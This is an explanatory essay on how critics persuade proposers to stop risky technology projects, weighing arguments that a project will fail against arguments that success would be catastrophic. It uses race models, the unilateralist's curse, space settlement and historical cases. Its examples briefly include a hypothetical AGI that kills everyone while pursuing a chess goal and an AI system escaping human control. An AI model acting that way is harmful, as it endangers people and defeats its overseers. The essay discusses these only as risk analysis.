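# Persuading actors to halt risky technology projects: arguments that the project will fail and arguments that success would be catastrophic

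## What arguments can be used to talk someone out of a dangerous project?

Technological restraint is the choice to slow, pause or give up a technology that people could develop, usually because of the harm it might do. It can result from laws, a shortage of money, or persuading the people behind a project to stop. Critics who try persuasion mostly argue either that the project will not work or that it would be a disaster if it did. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb, missile defence, the collection of unknown viruses from wild animals and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have used one or both of these arguments.

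A "proposer" is any person, team, company or government that wants to carry out a project and could decide to stop it. Proposers differ in how much they can stop. A researcher can drop a line of work, though colleagues may continue it. A team leader can turn a whole laboratory to something else. A funder can decline to renew a grant, which ends the work if no other funder steps in, even if no one in the laboratory has changed their mind. A government can cancel its own programme and forbid other people's.

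Persuasion here means changing the proposer's mind with reasons, without force, sabotage, shaming or legal compulsion. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, draws the same distinction in a list of ways to slow a technology. One entry is convincing researchers, funders, hardware makers and institutions to stop. Another is getting them to stop "even if they don’t agree with you", such as by negotiation, payments or public reproof. A proposer who takes a payment may want the project as much as before, and may return to it when the money runs out. Public reproof exposes the proposer to disapproval, regulation makes the work illegal or slow, and sabotage removes the means to do it, but none of these requires the proposer to believe anything new about the project. In practice the two can overlap, because a funder persuaded by critics may then cut off a researcher who still disagrees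 with them.

### Failure, dangerous failure and catastrophe

A project is a technical success if its developers build what they set out to build, whether or not the result is good. The failure argument is that a project will probably not achieve technical success, or not at a worthwhile cost. The catastrophe argument is that technical success would itself cause a disaster.

The word "fail" is ambiguous here. A reactor can fail by never producing power, which wastes its backers' money, or by running and then melting down, which can hurt people who had no part in the project. A critic who warns of a meltdown is making a dangerous-failure argument, which is an argument that the project may go wrong in a way that harms others, as in an accident or a leak.

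The risk researcher Seth Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, defines a "great downside dilemma" as a choice over a gamble with civilisation at stake. Technologies that pose this dilemma could greatly improve the human condition, but they may also "fail, and fail catastrophically", so that civilisation could perish. Baum compares the gamble to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, which a comfortable person would refuse but a desperate one might consider.

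Baum's oldest case is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some of the physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance was exceptionally small, but their report on the question ended by calling further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. All three arguments apply to this project: the bomb might fail to work (the failure argument), it might ignite the atmosphere (a dangerous failure), or it might work as designed and give the world nuclear weapons, with ruinous results (the catastrophe argument).

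Baum's examples of the dilemma are not all of one type. Stratospheric geoengineering, the injection of particles high in the atmosphere to block some sunlight, fits the dangerous-failure pattern. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise quickly towards where they would have been, and a population already in trouble would face a second disaster. With messages to extraterrestrials, the worry is about technical success. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send one to a star cluster 25,000 light years away. Such a message could do harm only if it arrived and the recipients turned out to be hostile.

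Some cases are hard to classify as either a dangerous failure or a catastrophic success. Baum describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to reason across many domains) whose makers program it to excel at chess, and which kills everyone while converting the planet into a computer for calculating better moves. The makers have succeeded if they set out to build a machine that pursues the goal they typed in, but have failed dangerously if they wanted one that does what they want. A critic and a proposer can therefore agree on what would happen and still disagree about whether it is a failure.

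The three arguments are worth distinguishing because they call for different responses from the proposer. Better engineering or more money can answer the argument that the project will fail. Safeguards can, at least in principle, answer the argument that it will fail dangerously. Greater competence doesn't answer the argument that success would be catastrophic, because it brings the feared result sooner.

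### Other reasons to stop

Critics also have arguments that do not rely on predicting failure or catastrophe. The one people often accept most readily is that a safer route leads to the same goal. Baum points out that cutting greenhouse gas emissions reduces the harm from both global warming and a sudden halt to geoengineering, so it helps whether or not geoengineering is used. He extends this idea to AGI, arguing that people in desperate circumstances are more willing to gamble, so improving the general human condition makes gambling on AGI less attractive.

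Another form of the failure argument is that a project would not be worth its price even if the engineering worked. The cartoonist Zach Weinersmith applied this to solar power from space in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A solar panel in orbit collects perhaps ten times as much energy as the same area on the ground, so putting it there and keeping it running must cost less than ten panels in a desert. Using his rough figures of $2,000 per kilogram launched and 20 kilograms per panel, launch alone would cost $40,000 per panel. Supporters can answer that the power need not come back to Earth. Skran (2024), in *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, proposes using it for factories and data centres in orbit, while conceding that beaming it to the ground is not a sure thing.

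A critic can also argue that it is too early for the project. Some people hold that nobody should send high-power messages to the stars until humanity better understands the risks, a position Baum reports as controversial. A proposer who accepts this argument can keep the goal and only has to delay the project. This makes it the natural argument for a moratorium, an agreed pause on a line of work that usually lasts until stated conditions are met. Skran objects that hard things take a long time and so need an early start: someone with fifty years to deal with climate change would be foolish to spend forty of them waiting for better technology.

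A different kind of objection is that a project that benefits people on average can still wrong those who bear its risks without consenting to them. Nobody knows whether human beings can be conceived, carried and born away from Earth, or whether the children could grow up to have children of their own. In *Answers to Every Question You’ve Ever Wondered About Space Settlement*, biologist Kelly Weinersmith and her husband Zach conclude that founding any large settlement without that knowledge would be "experimenting on babies". Adults can accept the danger for themselves, but not for a child who does not yet exist.

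The remaining argument appeals to self-interest, on the grounds that the proposer will not be the one who benefits. Grace makes this argument with simple two-player games about rival builders of AI. In an ordinary arms race, a player spends one unit to build, and whoever ends up with more weapons takes the other side's ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. In what Grace calls the "suicide race", building by either player destroys everything, so each player loses ten units and a builder also loses the one it spent. Neither player then has a reason to build, even if the other is building.

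Between these lies a game in which building brings a 50% chance of destruction:

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| You build | you expect to lose 6 | you expect to lose 1 |
| You do not build | you expect to lose 10 | you lose nothing |

With the payoffs Grace uses, which are admittedly made up, building is always the better choice when the chance of destruction is below 45% and never when it is above 90%. Between those figures, the best move is to copy the rival. The appeal to self-interest is strong only where the disaster would reach the proposer too. Otherwise, the critic has to rely on the proposer caring about the strangers who would be harmed.

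### Hirschman's three objections

In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) made a similar inventory for politics. He studied two centuries of opposition to civil rights, wider voting rights and the welfare state, and found three recurring arguments. Futility is the claim that a reform will produce only superficial change. Perversity is the claim that it will produce the exact opposite of its intended effect. Jeopardy is the claim that the reform, though feasible and perhaps desirable in itself, would do too much harm, typically by endangering some earlier achievement.

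Hirschman's futility argument loosely resembles the argument that a project will fail. A critic making the futility argument may grant that parliament will pass a law and officials will carry it out, but insist that the law will leave the deep structure of society unchanged. The critic of a machine usually makes the cruder argument that it will not run.

Perversity is the worst match for the catastrophe argument, although the two seem the most alike. A perverse reform produces the opposite of its intended result, as when a grab for liberty ends in tyranny, whereas the project in a catastrophe argument works as intended, as when a weapon meant to destroy cities does so. Jeopardy is a closer match because it also presupposes that the change is feasible. In its standard form, however, it involves weighing one kind of progress against another, which a critic who fears human extinction is not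 doing.

Hirschman argues that critics of reform endorse its aims, sincerely or not, and attack its means because prevailing opinion admires those aims. Critics of technology may not need to be so indirect, since someone who objects to a new weapon can attack the aim openly. Hirschman adds that futility and perversity are hard to argue together, because a reform can hardly have no effect and a terrible effect at once, and that different critics generally make the two arguments.

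He did not think these arguments belonged only to conservatives. Any group out of power can use them, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds them on the left as well as the right. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, Sunstein (2022) accepts that the objections are sometimes correct. One of his examples is automatic enrolment in American pension plans, where critics say that a low default contribution of 3% can leave people saving less in total than if they had chosen for themselves. But he thinks many uses of the three objections are speculation without evidence, which appeals to people who already want the reform to fail. His remedy is to test the objections. This works for a pension rule and for many arguments that a project will fail, because a prototype can settle them. But the only decisive test of some catastrophe arguments is the catastrophe itself. Critics then have to argue from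 theory, partial evidence and comparison with other cases, which gives the proposer some excuse for suspecting the kind of speculation Sunstein complains of.

### Two cases against settling space

Two books that favor holding off on space settlement illustrate the two main arguments. In *A City on Mars* (2023), the Weinersmiths mainly stress how difficult settlement would be. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney mainly argues that success would endanger humanity.

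The Weinersmiths began as enthusiasts. About two years into their research, Zach Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours, they had found so many problems that they changed the book's thesis, and they later cut about 30% of the text. The first problems are medical. Astronauts on six-month missions lost 1.5% of their bone mineral density a month, according to Scientific American's *Can We Even Have Babies in Space?*, an interview with the couple. The longest continuous stay in space is 437 days, and most people who have gone were middle-aged men in excellent health. Nobody knows whether Mars's gravity, about two-fifths of Earth's, is strong enough to keep people healthy for life.

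Mars settlers would also have to stay alive in a sealed building. The largest attempt at a closed ecosystem, Biosphere 2 in the 1990s, kept eight people alive for two years on 3.14 acres, but they were starving by the end, and staff outside had to pump in oxygen. SpaceX founder Elon Musk has spoken of a million people on Mars within a few decades. Weinersmith and Weinersmith estimate that feeding them in the same way would take greenhouses the size of Singapore.

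Their book also makes some arguments about catastrophe. They fear that China and the United States might fight over the few hundred acres at the Moon's poles that have both ice and near-constant sunlight, and that heavy objects moving fast above the Earth would give humanity another way to destroy itself. In a review also titled *A City on Mars*, Foust accepted the biological and physical obstacles, which he said even supporters of settlement recognise, but found the talk of war much harder to believe. The Weinersmiths oppose settlement for now because they think its benefits do not yet justify the risks and the work.

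As Skran observes, Deudney starts from the assumption that space settlement will succeed. He argues that the political consequences would be disastrous. Colonies would be far apart and hard to govern together, and their people would grow apart from Earth's, eventually even in biology. Any society able to steer asteroids away from Earth could learn to steer them towards it. This outside threat would push governments on Earth towards tyranny, and sooner or later there would be war. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, quotes Deudney's forecast of "highly violent war, extreme levels of oppression, and the eventual extinction of humanity". Deudney would keep satellites that watch the Earth and monitor treaties, but would give up colonies for at least several centuries. Milligan accordingly calls this kind of scepticism "time indexed", since it holds that settlement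 would be too early as well as catastrophic.

Some people who worry about catastrophic technology don't see space colonisation as dangerous. Baum lists it among the technologies that pose no great downside dilemma, and objects to it for now only because refuges on Earth would protect people more cheaply.

The main reply to Deudney comes from Al Globus of the National Space Society, which promotes settlement. In The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, he objects that Deudney never compares a future with settlements to one without them. If everyone lived on Earth, a nuclear war, a pandemic or the eruption of a supervolcano could kill them all. If some people lived elsewhere, the species would survive the same event, and the settlers could help repopulate the Earth. Globus also thinks asteroids make poor weapons. An asteroid will miss the Earth if its arrival time changes by only a few minutes,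 but making one hit requires years of precise control, which anyone tracking asteroids could see. A state that wanted to cause destruction would find nuclear warheads easier to use and hide.

Globus is right to demand the comparison, and his point about asteroids weakens several of Deudney's threats. But his own side of the comparison depends on settlements that could survive without Earth, and the Weinersmiths' evidence counts against him. Zach Weinersmith puts the population needed at around a million, possibly far more, partly because a modern economy's microchips come from a supply network of billions of people. A smaller settlement could add to rivalry between states without being a refuge. The same evidence suggests that Deudney's interplanetary wars are further off, and his case was already weak on timing. A largely admiring reviewer in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and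 society, noted that Deudney gives no date for the conflict and that English colonists in America took some 150 years to rebel. The reviewer also feared that adding up risks in this way would make almost any action, or inaction, unacceptable. Milligan doubts that anyone can predict the outcome of such a complex process. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the skies*, takes the dangers seriously and proposes to meet them with new institutions, including a form of world federation.

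### Technologies that people have held back

A proposer may answer all of these arguments by saying that someone will eventually build any valuable technology. Grace's counter-examples are technologies that seem to have substantial economic value but have been researched or used much more slowly than they could have been because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The United States Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although by Grace's figure the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have done almost no human genetic modification, without any explicit agreement among them, and a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

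The list is informal, and Grace offers the economic values as guesses, but it is enough to refute the claim that valuable technologies always go ahead. It is weaker evidence that persuasion works, since many of the entries involve regulators, courts or public disgust. The strep A case also suggests that restraint can lead to deaths. The entry closest to non-hostile persuasion concerns recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. The early researchers organised a moratorium themselves, and followed it with guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

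## How much does each argument have to prove?

A critic only has to make going ahead look worse than stopping. That doesn't require proving that the project is certain to fail, or that its success is certain to be a disaster. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how strong the critic's case must be.

### One proposer and no rivals

Suppose a project costs $10 million and returns $100 million if it achieves technical success and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of technical success is p, the proposer can expect a return of $100 million × p, so the project is worth its cost whenever p is above 10%. A critic who relies on the failure argument therefore has to convince the proposer that the project is more than 90% likely to fail. A larger return makes this harder. If success returned $1 billion, the critic would have to convince the proposer that failure was more than 99% likely.

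Now add a chance r that technical success turns out to be a catastrophe. In that case the proposer gets no prize and suffers a loss of L. The expected value of the project becomes:

p × [100 × (1 − r) − r × L] − 10

If p is 0.5, the project is no longer worthwhile when r exceeds 80/(100 + L). This threshold is about 7% for a loss of 1,000 and 40% for a loss of 100. So the catastrophe argument can succeed by establishing a much smaller probability than the failure argument must, if the loss is large and the proposer would suffer from it.

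Often the proposer would not suffer the disaster. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, points out that a missile mainly damages the enemy and endangers its developer only through the enemy's response, whereas an AI system that escaped human control would threaten its developer directly. L covers only the losses that a proposer suffers or cares about. For someone who would be unharmed by the disaster and indifferent to its victims, L is zero, and the project in this example pays until r reaches 80%. Even then, it stops paying only because a disaster would deprive the proposer of the prize. To such a proposer, the catastrophe argument is only an argument that the project may not pay.

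Doubts about feasibility lower the chance of catastrophe that a critic has to establish:

| Chance of technical success | Chance of catastrophe that stops the project if L = 100 | The same if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 40% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 25% | 4.5% |
| 15% | 17% | 3.0% |
| 12% | 8% | 1.5% |

For the proposer, the two arguments reinforce each other. The effect is small while the project looks promising, since cutting the chance of success from 100% to 50% barely changes the threshold. It becomes large only when the project is already barely worth its cost.

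Evidence that a project won't work gives its backers a reason to quit, but it makes the danger of success a weaker reason for a regulator to intervene. Suppose the regulator wants to prevent harm to the public and does not mind if the proposer wastes money. If L is now the public's loss, the expected harm is p × r × L, which falls as p falls. With r at 10% and L at 1,000, the expected harm is 50 if the project has an even chance of working, but 15 if it has a 15% chance. If the money and effort needed to stop the project are worth 20, stopping it is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

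This conflict disappears if the danger comes from failure. Suppose that one failure in ten causes an accident costing the public 1,000. The expected harm is 50 when the project has an even chance of working, and rises to 85 when that chance drops to 15%. A critic making the dangerous-failure argument can therefore tell both the proposer and the regulator that the project is likely to fail.

### Two sides in a race

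Rivals change the sums. In Grace's race games, building costs one unit and the stakes are ten. The payoffs given earlier were for a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds. Calling that chance d gives the general version, with these expected payoffs for you:

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −1 − 10d | 9 − 20d |
| You do not build | −10 | 0 |

If only one player builds, that player loses 1 for building, then either loses another 10 in a catastrophe, with probability d, or gains 10. The other player loses 10 in both cases, either from the catastrophe or from the rival's success.

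If the rival is not building, building is worthwhile only when 9 − 20d is above zero, which gives the lower threshold of 45%. If the rival is building, joining in is better when −1 − 10d is above −10, which gives the upper threshold of 90%. Between these thresholds, each side does best by copying the other, so a race and a mutual pause are both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone.

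These games treat doom as no worse than losing to the rival, since each is a loss of ten units. If doom is instead a loss of D units, the lower threshold becomes 9/(10 + D), which is about 8% when D is 100 and under 1% when D is 1,000. The upper threshold stays at 90% however large D is. If the rival is going to build anyway, doom is equally likely and equally bad whether or not a player joins in, so the size of the loss doesn't affect the choice. Convincing both sides that doom would be worse therefore gives them a stronger reason to hold back together, but it gives no extra reason to a side that is sure the other will go ahead.

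Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a model of two powers racing to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays for the investment and wins the prize if the system is safe, but both powers suffer if it is unsafe. Suppose the investment is 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, and each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster. A power with no rival should wait until the prize is worth 1,020. A power that expects to be beaten should deploy once the prize is worth 20, because it would be exposed to the disaster either way. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", where each side deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. If each side would lose 2,000 in a disaster, the range would run from 20 to 2,020, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which both sides deploy when a lone actor would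 wait. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting means survival and a more destructive war is a stronger reason not to strike first.

Tan's result is the most serious theoretical objection to relying on the catastrophe argument in a race. But it assumes that waiting doesn't affect the likelihood of disaster, which would be wrong if a second builder added a danger of its own. If each builder in Grace's game brought a separate chance d of doom, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. With a loss of ten units from doom, joining a rival who was already building would be worthwhile only if d were below 68%. With a loss of a hundred, d would have to be below 9%.

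Holding back can also make the rival safer. In one of Grace's more detailed models, a player does best by going as slowly as possible, even though the assumptions seem to favor racing. A player who puts everything into safety gives up any chance of building AI first, and the rival puts nothing into safety. Unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. Going slowly is still best because half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe one for the player. Grace admits that the models "probably aren't very good", and uses them mainly to show that intuition is a poor guide to whether to race.

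Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also assume that restraint reduces the danger. They model two states that can race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant fields. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still win, though less often. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, each does what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

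A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. If the loser of a safe race still got 30% of what the winner got, the thresholds from the same formulas would be about 0.8 and 5.9. A critic can therefore strengthen the case for a pause by arguing that winning is worth less than the racers think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) do this in *Against racing to AGI*, where they say it is not obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

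Roussel and colleagues also conclude that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes states readier to pause. This would help anyone arguing that the project will fail, but their equations don't quite support it. One of the two states always wins in the model, so the term they describe as technological uncertainty measures how much a lead or a burst of speed determines who wins, not the chance that both states fail.

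Grace's game can be adapted to allow for that by setting the chance of doom to zero and giving each attempt to build an independent chance q of working. A lone builder spends 1 unit for a chance q of gaining 10, so building is worthwhile only if q is above 0.1. If both players build, each is as likely to take the other's 10 units as to lose its own, so each expects to lose only the 1 unit it spent. A player who stands aside while the rival builds expects to lose 10q, so building is again the better choice only if q is above 0.1.

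The failure argument therefore has a single threshold, the same one the lone proposer faced, with no middle range in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. A government convinced that its own attempt has less than a 10% chance of working should stop even if its rival carries on, and it needs no treaty or trust to do so. This holds even if the rival's odds are better, because building helps a government only if its own machine works. But rivalry raises the stakes. If the loser stood to lose 1,000 units, the critic would have to convince each government that its chance of success, q, was below 0.1%.

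### When one optimist is enough

Both sides in these games know the odds. Real proposers have to guess them, and they guess differently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who could each carry out a project alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and their estimates of the project's value contain random errors, with no general bias towards optimism. If the project is in fact harmful, and each of N actors has an independent chance e of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

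1 − (1 − e)^N

If five actors each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 41%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a future in which any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. With twenty actors and the same error rate, the chance rises to 88%.

This standard is hard to meet by persuasion. If a critic completely convinces four of the five actors, there is still a 10% chance that the fifth goes ahead. A critic who cannot tell in advance which of the five will misjudge the project has to reduce each one's chance of error to about 1% to hold the chance that any of them goes ahead at 5%.

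Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, even if the average bidder is right. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

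Overestimating a project's feasibility usually harms others less than underestimating its danger. Someone who wrongly believes a machine will work mostly wastes their own money. But if a project looks difficult and its success would be catastrophic, the actor who tries it will tend to both overrate its chances and underrate its danger. A critic can stop that actor by correcting either mistake.

Actors who know about the unilateralist's curse can guard against it by pooling their evidence, requiring a larger margin of benefit before acting, or letting the group decide. The microbiologists who agreed to the recombinant DNA moratorium in 1974 let the group decide.

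*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse applies only to people who act naively on their own impressions. A scientist's decision to publish a risky paper matters only if nobody else publishes it, in which case the others have presumably judged it harmful, and the scientist has reason to doubt their own favourable impression. But if everyone reasoned this way and always kept quiet, their silence would reveal nothing about what they thought. The post therefore proposes that scientists with a favourable impression publish only some of the time. For fifteen scientists whose impressions are 75% accurate, the recommended rate is about 15%.

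The post's rule helps, but it still leaves a large risk of error. If all fifteen followed their impressions, a harmful paper would be published 99% of the time. Under the rule, that falls to about 43%, and a beneficial paper would go unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The post recommends collaboration as the better remedy, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues advise.

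A different objection is that people who act alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves accept that history does not clearly favour a rule of going along with the group. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. The objection counts somewhat against a general rule of conformity, but much less where one mistake could outweigh all the earlier successes.

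### "Someone else will do it"

A proposer who accepts the danger may still reply that stopping is pointless because someone else will pursue the project. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Grace quotes, Bostrom describes a version of this argument in which the more powerful a technology promises to be, the more certain we can be that someone will develop it.

The one-proposer model shows how much the reply is worth. Let h be the chance that someone else does the same project, with the same odds, if the proposer stops. Stopping then prevents only a share 1 − h of the expected catastrophe, so the proposer should count the loss as (1 − h) × L. With p at 0.5 and L at 1,000, the chance of catastrophe needed to stop the project changes as follows:

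| Chance that someone else does it | Chance of catastrophe that stops the project |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 100% | 80% |

The reply that someone else will step in is strong if replacement is nearly certain, but it weakens quickly below that. If the proposer thinks replacement is 50% likely, the critic needs less than twice the evidence they would need if no one else would step in. For the reply to hold, the replacement must also come just as soon and be just as dangerous. Grace argues that even a delay of a couple of years could be valuable, because safety research would continue and politics and public opinion could change.

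Proposers can also misjudge h. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

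People can also make the reply true by acting on it, since each person who does so becomes the "someone else" in everybody else's reasoning. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They offered volunteers, mostly students, ten euros each to agree to the killing of a healthy mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, but the volunteers learned this only afterwards. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, knowing that all eight of their group's mice would die if even one member took it. In the groups, 58.6% took the money, including at least one person in every group, so all the mice died.

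The deaths resulted mostly from the rule. Even if people in groups had been no more willing to kill than people deciding alone, fewer than one group in a hundred would have spared its mice. The rise from 46.0% to 58.6% is better evidence that people used the excuse, as is the finding that those who thought their choice least likely to matter were the most willing to take the money. The rise is modest and only just significant (p = 0.04), but Falk and colleagues found the same effect when people chose between keeping ten euros and giving fifteen to children with cancer.

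Another version of the reply is that someone else will do it worse. In 2016, when members of parliament wanted to suspend British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, Boris Johnson told them that other Western countries would happily supply the weapons with fewer scruples. Tan calls the resulting incentive to go first the "saviour premium" and calculates it by multiplying the loss from a disaster by the difference in safety. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 and a power believes its own system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, going first is worth an extra 100 to it. A critic who stresses how terrible the disaster would be increases the premium. Every competitor may believe that it is the safest, although at most one can be right. A proposer who gives this reply is more likely to respond to evidence that its own system is no safer than anyone else's.

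None of this settles whether the reply excuses anyone. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief imprisoned over the collapse of the energy company Enron, said that the firm would have found another finance chief if he had refused to take part, and that this was no excuse. Many people seem to agree when the act is plainly wrong. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper on a series of experiments, reported that people used the excuse where no social norm condemned the selfish choice, but not where one did. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) said only that the data were consistent with a clear norm having this effect. If norms do have this effect, critics could weaken the reply by persuading a profession that the work is wrong, without having to prove that no one else would do it.

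### What the models leave out

In practice, proposers rarely calculate this way, partly because they are attached to their projects. The fact that people are racing is therefore poor evidence that racing serves their interests. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares rival developers to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates to stop their enemies from getting one first. A city that sees others doing this has no evidence from it that the horses contain treasure.

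In the models, the chance of technical success and the chance of catastrophe are also separate numbers, but the same evidence may change both. A critic therefore can't assume that every doubt about feasibility leaves the danger unchanged. If a machine turns out to be harder to control than its designers thought, it is less likely to work as intended and more likely to do harm. Finding that it needs ten times as much money, however, may reduce its chance of being built without making it any safer if it is.

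Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. They include only two players and expect that adding more would make a pause harder to sustain. They treat each state as a single decision-maker, although a governing party facing an election may care more about the next few years than about the country's long-term interest. They assume both sides agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. The model also ends when one side succeeds, whereas in practice the loser might carry on and build a dangerous system of its own.

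Perhaps the largest omission from the simple games is time. Their players choose once, while real developers can speed up, slow down and watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. The paper describes a pattern in which the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety knowledge, then pauses until either that knowledge or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause while the danger is fairly low, but race once they are too far beyond what is safe. A leader in this model can stop for a while without giving up the race, which none of the one-shot games allows.

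## When does the argument that a project will fail stop it?

In the single-proposer example, a $10 million project with a $100 million prize stops being worthwhile only when it is more than 90% likely to fail. Critics can rarely defend a figure like that. They usually have a specific reason for doubt, and these reasons differ in how much they rule out and who can check them.

### Grounds for predicting failure

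A physical limit leaves a project fewer ways to succeed than any other obstacle does. No amount of money can make a machine give out more energy than it takes in, and an outsider can check this in a textbook. The US patent office does not ordinarily ask inventors for a working model, but it makes an exception for perpetual motion machines.

To stop a project by arguing that it will fail, a critic has to show that a limit blocks every route to the goal, and most limits block only one. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) describes a wartime example. A uranium bomb needs nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. From 1939 the German chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth tried to separate it in a heated tube that worked well on lighter elements. The tube worked badly on uranium's only practical gas, whose molecules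 are large and soft, and they gave up on it in autumn 1941. They then turned to centrifuges. Wartime shortages and bombing kept these at the experimental stage, but centrifuges are now the cheapest way to separate uranium-235.

A weaker argument for failure is that the project needs a component nobody can make yet. The critic has to say how well the component must perform, how far the best existing version falls short, and how quickly it is improving. The people with the test results usually work on the project, so outsiders have to rely on publications, former staff or official inquiries. Even insiders find the rate of improvement hard to predict.

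Critics who argue that a project will run over budget or finish late concede that it can be built. Outsiders can often find the figures for a public project, though seldom for a private one. But a higher cost only raises the chance of success needed to justify the project. If a project that would return $100 million on success costs $14.5 million instead of $10 million, that chance rises from 10% to 14.5%. Delay matters more when the result is useless after a certain date, as with a weapon meant for a war already under way.

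Outsiders can most easily argue that a project will fail by pointing to the record of similar projects. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed reference class forecasting from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster sets aside the details of the plan, compares the results of similar past projects with their estimates, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 transport projects, nine in ten of which cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Under British transport guidance based on this work, planners were to add 40% to a rail estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

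Other kinds of project have larger cost overruns. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report average overruns of 120% for nuclear power stations and 157% for the Olympic Games. Information technology projects average 73%, but about one in six is in a group that averages 447%. Of all the projects in the database, 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5% met both targets and delivered the promised benefits.

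These figures justify distrusting a project's budget, but they are weak evidence that a new machine won't work. All 258 transport projects were finished, and nobody doubted that a railway could be built. Even a 120% overrun would raise the break-even chance of success in the $10 million example only from 10% to 22%. A proposer can also dispute which past projects are used for comparison. The builders of the first nuclear-powered aircraft could have compared it with new aircraft, new reactors or secret weapons programmes, and would have got a different answer each time.

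Some people who propose projects are glad not to know how hard the work will be. Hirschman argued in 1967 that planners who underestimate a task are often lucky, because they start work they would otherwise have refused and then find inventive ways to finish it. Flyvbjerg later tested this on 2,062 projects and found that the average project cost more and delivered less than expected. Hirschman's argument may still hold for a few exceptional projects, and the backers of a risky technology tend to believe theirs is one of them.

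### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In 1946 the US Air Force began work on a nuclear-powered aircraft, whose range would not depend on how much fuel it could carry. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, when it employed more than 7,000 contractor staff. It had cost about $1.04 billion, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Engines had run on reactor heat on the ground, but nobody had built a prototype of the aircraft.

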